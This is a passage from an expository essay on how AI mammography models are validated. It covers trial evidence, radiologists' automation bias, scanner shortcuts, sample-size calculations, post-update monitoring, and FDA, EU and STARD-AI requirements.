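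The trials also don't report how often the AI's marks fell on the cancer that doctors later found. Hernström and colleagues show one example, with a mark around a 5 mm cancer. PRAIM's safety net provides some indirect evidence. It showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. In many of these cases the radiologist presumably saw something suspicious in the marked region. But further imaging could have found a cancer elsewhere in the breast, and the published counts don't show how often that happened.

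Researchers have checked in retrospective studies whether AI systems mark the cancer itself. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) assessed a commercial system on 1,200 British mammograms, by breast and by lesion. The lesion analysis took account of where the system had placed its marks, so a high score for the correct breast wasn't enough. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) went back to the earlier screening exams of 429 women with interval cancers and had two radiologists judge whether the AI had located the cancer correctly. A trial could do the same with its stored marks. As with heat maps, a mark on the lesion wouldn't prove that the score came from the lesion, but frequent misses would be a warning that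 the system might be relying on something else.

### Do radiologists notice wrong advice?

Radiologists in the trials often overruled the AI. In MASAI they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-scoring group, despite the instruction to recall unless the alarm was obviously false. In PRAIM they rejected 52% of the safety-net alerts they saw. These figures show that radiologists didn't follow the AI blindly, but not whether they overruled it in the right cases. Eisemann and colleagues say that only follow-up will show whether the rejected alerts included missed cancers.

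Experiments can test this directly by giving radiologists advice that is known to be wrong. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of correct answers:

| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
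| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group answered incorrectly more than half the time. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. Choosing among several BI-RADS categories is also a different task from deciding whether to recall a woman.

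*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they changed their assessments after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Such readers may become more certain without having seen new evidence.

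Lång and colleagues argue that access to the scores and marks did not cause harmful automation bias in MASAI, because the false-positive rate stayed the same. But that rate covers only false alarms, where the radiologist can look at the marked region and see nothing suspicious. A wrongly low score comes with no mark to check, and in MASAI it also meant that only one radiologist read the exam. The interval cancer results are better evidence about these misses, since they show that the misses did not produce a large overall increase in interval cancers. They can't show how radiologists would cope if a new scanner made wrongly low scores more common.

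*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, questions the assumption that people and AI will catch each other's mistakes. It also describes algorithmic aversion, in which people reject the AI's information.

### Do good outcomes make the reasoning secondary?

ScreenTrustCAD's senior author, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie in 2023 that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in screening. A 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, treats the MASAI results as confirmation that AI-supported reading has a role in future screening. On this view, whether women benefit matters more than knowing how the model reaches its scores.

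A good argument for this position is that a shortcut audit can test only for cues that someone thought of, while a trial's outcomes reflect errors from every cause, including unsuspected shortcuts. If a hidden shortcut had made Transpara miss many more cancers in MASAI, the interval cancer rate should have risen, even if nobody could identify the cue. Programmes also judge radiologists largely by their results, without a full account of how they recognise a cancer.

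The opposing argument is that trial outcomes apply only to the conditions that produced them. An expert reacting to MASAI in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Without knowing what the scores depend on, nobody can predict which changes will affect them. Lång and colleagues accept that technical factors such as image processing will alter an AI system's performance, but expect them to matter less than differences between radiologists. That can't be relied on everywhere, because a scanner software update in Scotland more than doubled Mia's recall rate while the first human reader's stayed about the same.

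The outcomes argument is convincing for a programme that uses the same AI version, scanner model and reading procedure as MASAI, with similar women and radiologists. It weakens with each difference. Knowing that a model uses the right evidence wouldn't guarantee good results elsewhere either. Hickman and colleagues' single-manufacturer density models had no manufacturer shortcut, yet they did worse on other manufacturers' images. A model therefore needs to be tested in each new setting, even if it has no known shortcuts.

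Monitoring can provide part of that test. If all scores rise or fall after an update, the share of exams flagged will change noticeably within weeks. If the model becomes worse at telling cancers from other findings, this may not be clear until interval cancers appear, up to two years later. Lång and colleagues plan to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the software on them and compare the results with the known diagnoses. This would catch a new version that gives lower scores to cancers the old one found. It would not reveal a scanner shortcut, because all the stored images come from the same scanner model, and it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

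## What a validation study would have to establish

No single experiment can show that a mammography model uses the right evidence, but a developer can split that claim into narrower ones, decide in advance which result would refute each, and then test them. Pesapane and colleagues favour a similar approach for medical AI in general. They would accept a model that nobody fully understands, as long as developers register acceptance tests beforehand, check that results hold across scanners, sites and populations, and keep monitoring the product in use.

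The table lists five claims to establish for a model that detects cancer. The limits in the table are clinical choices, which the developer should set before seeing any results.

| Claim | Test and data | Result that would refute it | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes | Score the same exams before and after changing the view marker, contrast or image processing | More recall decisions change than the limit allows | Cues that nobody thought to change |
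| Scores fall when the lesion disappears | Replace biopsy-proven cancers with healthy-looking tissue, and edit healthy tissue as a control | Too many exams stay above the recall threshold | The model may use a shortcut as well as the lesion |
| Performance holds within each scanner, site, exam type and density group | Measure sensitivity and specificity in each group at the intended threshold | Either figure is clearly below the minimum in any group | Groups that nobody recorded, and shortcuts that work within a group |
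| Marks fall on the proven cancer | Compare the product's marks with the cancer's confirmed location | Marks hit the cancer too rarely, or no more often than chance | Whether the score came from the marked area |
| Results hold at new sites | Run the unchanged model at hospitals that supplied no development data | Performance falls by more than the limit allows | The new sites may share the same misleading cue |

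### Declaring what counts as evidence

If scores stay high after researchers remove the lesion from the image, a developer can always reply that the model detected risky tissue elsewhere. That reply is fair only if the product claims to predict risk and the developer listed such tissue as evidence before the test.

A validation study would also have to account for the time horizon. Klanecek and colleagues, whose study Pesapane and colleagues review, examined how explanations of a risk model's scores changed with the time to diagnosis. Up to about a year ahead, the explanations highlighted small areas, as they would for a lesion detector. At one to three years they seemed to reflect early signs of cancer, and beyond three years they reflected general properties of the breast, such as density. These explanations may not be faithful to the model, but they are a reasonable guide to what a developer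 should declare for each horizon.

One possible declaration would look like this:

| Evidence in the image | Product that detects cancer | Product that predicts risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass, suspicious calcifications or distortion | Main evidence | Acceptable for short-term risk |
| Density and tissue texture | Acceptable within a stated limit | Main evidence |
| Difference between the two breasts | Acceptable if a radiologist can inspect the area | Acceptable |
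| Surgical scar or biopsy clip | Not acceptable | Acceptable only if the developer declares it |
| Scanner, hospital or view marker | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

The developer should also show that each declared signal predicts cancer among exams from the same scanner and site. Otherwise, a signal labeled "tissue texture" could be image grain from a particular scanner. If the developer claims that the product both detects cancer and predicts risk, the product should give a separate score for each, so that a doctor knows whether to look for a lesion now or discuss prevention.

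### Setting limits for the editing tests

To show that an irrelevant cue has little effect on the model, the developer needs an equivalence test, which sets a limit on the change and requires the whole confidence interval to fall within it. Finding no statistically significant change isn't enough, because a small study will rarely detect one even if the cue matters. Suppose at most 1% of recall decisions may change when the view marker is removed. If none changes in 300 exams, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 1%, and the model passes. If one decision changes, the developer needs about 475 exams for the model to pass.

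Most screening exams score far below the recall threshold, so a sizeable shift in scores could change few recall decisions in a random sample. The developer should also report the average change in score and add exams that score close to the threshold.

Scanners are harder to test than printed markers. In the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses studies that repeat a measurement under different conditions, but accepts that these may be infeasible when repetition would harm patients, for example through radiation. Reprocessing raw images avoids this problem for changes in processing software, but not for changes of detector. Digital mammography systems first produce a raw image, which software then prepares for display. If a hospital has kept the raw files, the scanner's manufacturer can process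 the same exposure with the old and new software, and the cancer model can score both versions.

The lesion test also needs a numerical prediction. Suppose a model flags 10% of women without cancer, and its developer has declared that density may have a small effect on the score. The developer might then predict that no more than 15% of cancer exams will stay flagged after the cancer is removed from the image. If 60 out of 200 stay flagged, the share is 30% (95% interval about 24% to 37%), and the claim fails. The 200 should include cancers that the model missed, because exams that it flagged will tend to have higher scores even without the lesion. As a control, the same kind of edit in cancer-free exams should leave the share flagged at about 10%.

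### How many cancers each group needs

Performance within groups is the most expensive claim to test, because screening finds so few cancers. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

cancers. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 cancers. In the US screening exams that Tsue and colleagues used, 0.9% had cancer, so 246 cancers would require about 27,300 exams in each group.

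Comparing two groups takes even more. The last two rows assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Aim | Cancers in each group | Screening exams in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate 80% sensitivity to within 10 points | 62 | 6,900 |
| Estimate 80% sensitivity to within 5 points | 246 | 27,300 |
| Detect a difference between 80% and 70% | 294 | 32,700 |
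| Detect a difference between 80% and 75% | 1,094 | 121,600 |

Tsue and colleagues' US test set had 102 cancers, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. For the 14 cancers from the older scanner, the margin of error would be about 21 points.

The rarest group determines how many exams the study needs. If one scanner model takes 10% of a programme's images, the programme needs about 273,000 exams to collect 246 cancers from that scanner. The same exams can also be used to compare density groups, but testing every combination of scanner and density would require far more.

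A small study can also be inconclusive. Suppose the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 75% and the observed sensitivity is 80%. With 246 cancers, the interval is 75% to 85%, which just passes. With 102 cancers, the interval is 72% to 88%, so the true sensitivity could be above or below the minimum. The developer should report that result as inconclusive and collect more cases.

Even a good model may fail a study that requires it to pass in every group. If a model has a 90% chance of passing in each of 12 groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 28% chance of passing in all of them. A study with many groups therefore needs larger samples than the formula gives, or a rule for extending it in groups with borderline results.

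Software that rejects poor-quality images can make a model look better by removing the difficult cases, and the FDA suggests a worst-case analysis that treats every rejected case as an error. If the software rejects 12 of the 246 cancers from one scanner and the model finds 187 of the other 234, the model's sensitivity is 80% when the rejected cases are excluded and 76% when they count as misses. The FDA also warns that confidence intervals will be too narrow if the analysis treats several observations of one patient as independent, so a study shouldn't count a woman's four images as four separate cases.

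### Enriched samples and matched prevalence

An enriched dataset makes the study much smaller. This table compares two samples, each with 246 cancers, for a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The higher prevalence matches the UK screening test set that Tsue and colleagues used.

| | Ordinary screening sample | Enriched sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 0.9% | 31.4% |
| Total exams | 27,300 | 783 |
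| Margin of error for sensitivity | ±5 points | ±5 points |
| Margin of error for specificity | ±0.4 points | ±2.5 points |
| Share of flagged exams with cancer | 7% | 79% |

The enriched sample estimates sensitivity just as precisely with a thirty-fifth of the exams. But its estimate of specificity is less precise, and the share of its flagged exams that have cancer doesn't estimate the share in a real clinic. How curators choose cases can also introduce new shortcuts. It would be safer to include every cancer from a fixed period at each site and draw the cancer-free exams at random from the same scanners and months.

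If a study combines several sites, each should have the same ratio of cancers to non-cancers. Otherwise a model that gives higher scores to exams from one site can produce the AUC paradox. The bell-curve model of scores from Tsue and colleagues' simulations shows how much matching helps. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 at each of two sites but gives higher scores to every exam from one of them. In the unmatched sample, that site supplies 85% of the cancers and 10% of the non-cancers, about the same as the UK's shares in Tsue and colleagues' test data. In the matched sample, each site supplies half the cancers and half the non-cancers.

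| Extra score at one site, in standard deviations | AUC within each site | Pooled AUC, unmatched | Pooled AUC, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Matching prevalence across sites nearly removes the distortion when the shift is small, but makes the pooled AUC too low when the shift is large, which is the safer error for a regulator. Tsue and colleagues therefore suggest that pivotal trials, the main studies behind an application for approval, should consider matching. Matching isn't enough by itself, because the pooled AUC can still hide a site where the model does badly.

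A validation study needs a run of consecutive screening exams, even if it also uses enriched samples. The best design would use enriched samples to estimate sensitivity in each group and consecutive exams to measure how many women the model would recall.

### New sites and confirmed locations

In its draft, the FDA says that test data should generally come from sites that didn't contribute to development, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. This guards against a model that has learned cues specific to one hospital, but not against a cue that hospitals share. If all the test hospitals send women with lumps to their newest scanner, a model that treats a new scanner as a sign of cancer may do well at all of them. The FDA notes that spurious correlations are particularly hard to identify if the development and validation data contain the same confounders.

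A developer should therefore choose at least one site where the suspected link is absent or reversed. For example, one hospital might use its older scanner for diagnostic exams and its newer one for screening. Three sites chosen this way would provide better evidence than ten with the same referral pattern.

A validation study should test the marks separately at new sites, because their accuracy and the model's may not change together. Pesapane and colleagues describe a study by Moffett and colleagues in which a model's explanations still fell on the relevant parts of lesions at outside hospitals, even though its AUC for some tasks declined. The marks could also become less accurate while the AUC holds steady. The validation study should compare the marks with the cancer's confirmed location, using a measure of overlap that corrects for chance, and include the cancers that the model missed.

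### Using feature analysis to find unlisted cues

All of these tests except the comparison at new sites depend on someone having listed the right cues or groups. A sparse autoencoder can help researchers find possible cues that nobody has listed. For example, if a feature that raises the score responds mostly to biopsy clips, a radiologist may recognise the pattern by looking at the images that activate the feature most.

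A suspected shortcut still has to be tested. An autoencoder like the one in the Mammo-SAE study has 16,384 features. Even if none of them were linked to the scanner, testing each at the 5% significance level would produce about 819 false discoveries. Researchers should therefore turn the suspicion into a prediction, such as "painting out the clip will lower the score more than painting out an equally large patch nearby", and test it on exams from other women. They can also remove the suspected feature from the activations and compare the effect with that of removing random features.

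These confirmatory exams must be separate from the final test set. If the developer retrains the model after finding that it uses clips, the exams that revealed the problem have influenced the new model and can't test it independently. The FDA likewise advises against adjusting a model in response to its test results. A search that finds nothing suspicious shouldn't count as a pass, because the autoencoder may have missed a cue.

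### Monitoring after a scanner or software change

A validation result applies to the model version and images tested. In Scotland, Mia's recall rate jumped after a software update to the mammography machines, even though Mia had not changed. A programme should therefore retest the model after such an update.

Before the update, the hospital could process stored raw images with the new software and repeat the irrelevant-cue test. Afterwards, it could run the model for a while without letting it influence care and count the exams it flags. If the model normally flags 10% of exams, the share flagged in a sample of 1,000 should fall between about 8% and 12%, so a rise to 13% would stand out. A jump as large as the Scottish one would be visible after about 100 exams. The radiologists' recall rate is a useful control because a change in which women attend screening would probably affect it too.

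A fall in sensitivity takes much longer to detect. To detect a drop from 80% to 70%, the programme would need 294 cancers from before the update and 294 from after it, or about 32,700 exams in each period. A centre that screens 20,000 women a year would need more than a year and a half to collect the second group, plus time for interval cancers to appear. Centres with the same scanner, software and model version should therefore pool their results and also report each centre's results separately.

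US rules are more specific about changes to the model than about changes to the scanner. The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) concerns plans for future changes to AI software. Manufacturers with such a plan can update their AI after clearance without a new application for each covered change (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). But a scanner update comes from another company, and the maker of the AI may not know about it.

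The FDA's draft guidance recommends that manufacturers watch for shifts in input data, changes in patients or disease prevalence, and changes in how people use the product. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application, the route for devices similar to one already on the market, unless the rules for that type of device call for one. It can make a plan a condition of approval for devices that go through the stricter premarket approval route.

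### What regulators and journals ask for

In the draft, the FDA warns that models can learn image features unique to particular scanners or clinical sites, and gives the example of a dataset in which every diseased case came from the same instrument. The draft's recommendations cover some of the five claims better than others.

| Claim | Recommendation in the FDA draft | What the developer must still decide |
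| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant cues don't change the score | Assess robustness to foreseeable changes in inputs, where the risk justifies it | Which cues to change, and how much change is acceptable |
| Removing the lesion lowers the score | No specific test | The whole design |
| Performance holds within groups | Plan analyses by site, equipment, demographics and disease variables | How many cancers each group needs |
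| Marks fall on the cancer | Validate explanations and visualisations | The minimum hit rate |
| Results hold at new sites | Use test sites that did not supply development data | Which sites would expose a shared shortcut |

The biggest gap is in subgroup analysis. The FDA expects enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. For other subgroups, it asks for "reasonable numbers". A manufacturer could therefore report sensitivity on one scanner from a few dozen cancers, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a serious failure.

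For products that assist radiologists, the FDA says the main evidence usually comes from reader studies, which compare radiologists with and without the AI. These studies can show whether the product helps, but not what the model's score depends on. The FDA's draft guidance includes an example of an optional model card, which is a short public summary of a product's data and performance.

None of this is binding, and the document is still a draft. In October 2026 the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

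In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical evidence before selling a device and to monitor it afterwards. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems, including representative data, checks for bias, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. These requirements relate to performance within groups and at new sites, but neither law requires a lesion-removal test.

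*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that studies of diagnostic AI should report. The guideline has 40 items, of which 14 are new for AI and four are revisions of older ones, according to the study checklist *AUDIT-AI*. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes the test's intended use, its place in the clinical workflow, and the study's objectives and hypotheses. A developer could use these items to state whether a product detects cancer or predicts risk, and what evidence it should use. But the guideline sets no minimum performance, so a paper could report every item fully and still describe a model that depends on the scanner.

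### The cost of asking for more than outcomes

A study that tests all five claims needs thousands of exams with years of follow-up, lesion outlines from radiologists, access to raw images and cooperation from several hospitals. Small companies may not be able to pay for it. Waiting for the results could also delay women's diagnoses. In MASAI, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. If other programmes saw the same benefit, one that screens 100,000 women a year and waited a year for further validation would diagnose about 140 cancers later, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

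One could argue that regulators should ask only for good clinical outcomes, because a model that fails an editing test might still help radiologists find more cancers. Edited images are also artificial, so the failure may come from the edit.

This is a good argument against making every test compulsory, but it doesn't apply equally to all five. The irrelevant-cue test needs only a few hundred stored exams and no cancer diagnoses, so every developer could run it before release. Tests at new sites and within groups can catch failures that the averages in an outcome trial might hide, such as a failure on an uncommon scanner. Enriched archives could provide most of the early evidence on groups, and monitoring could add to it once the product is in use.

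The case for compulsory lesion-removal tests is weaker. A manufacturer that claims only better screening results can support that claim with a trial. But one that advertises a score as a measure of visible cancer is making a claim about how the model works, and should have to show that the score falls when the cancer is removed from the image. A manufacturer whose product displays marks should have to publish how often the marks fall on the cancer, since radiologists will use them to decide where to look.
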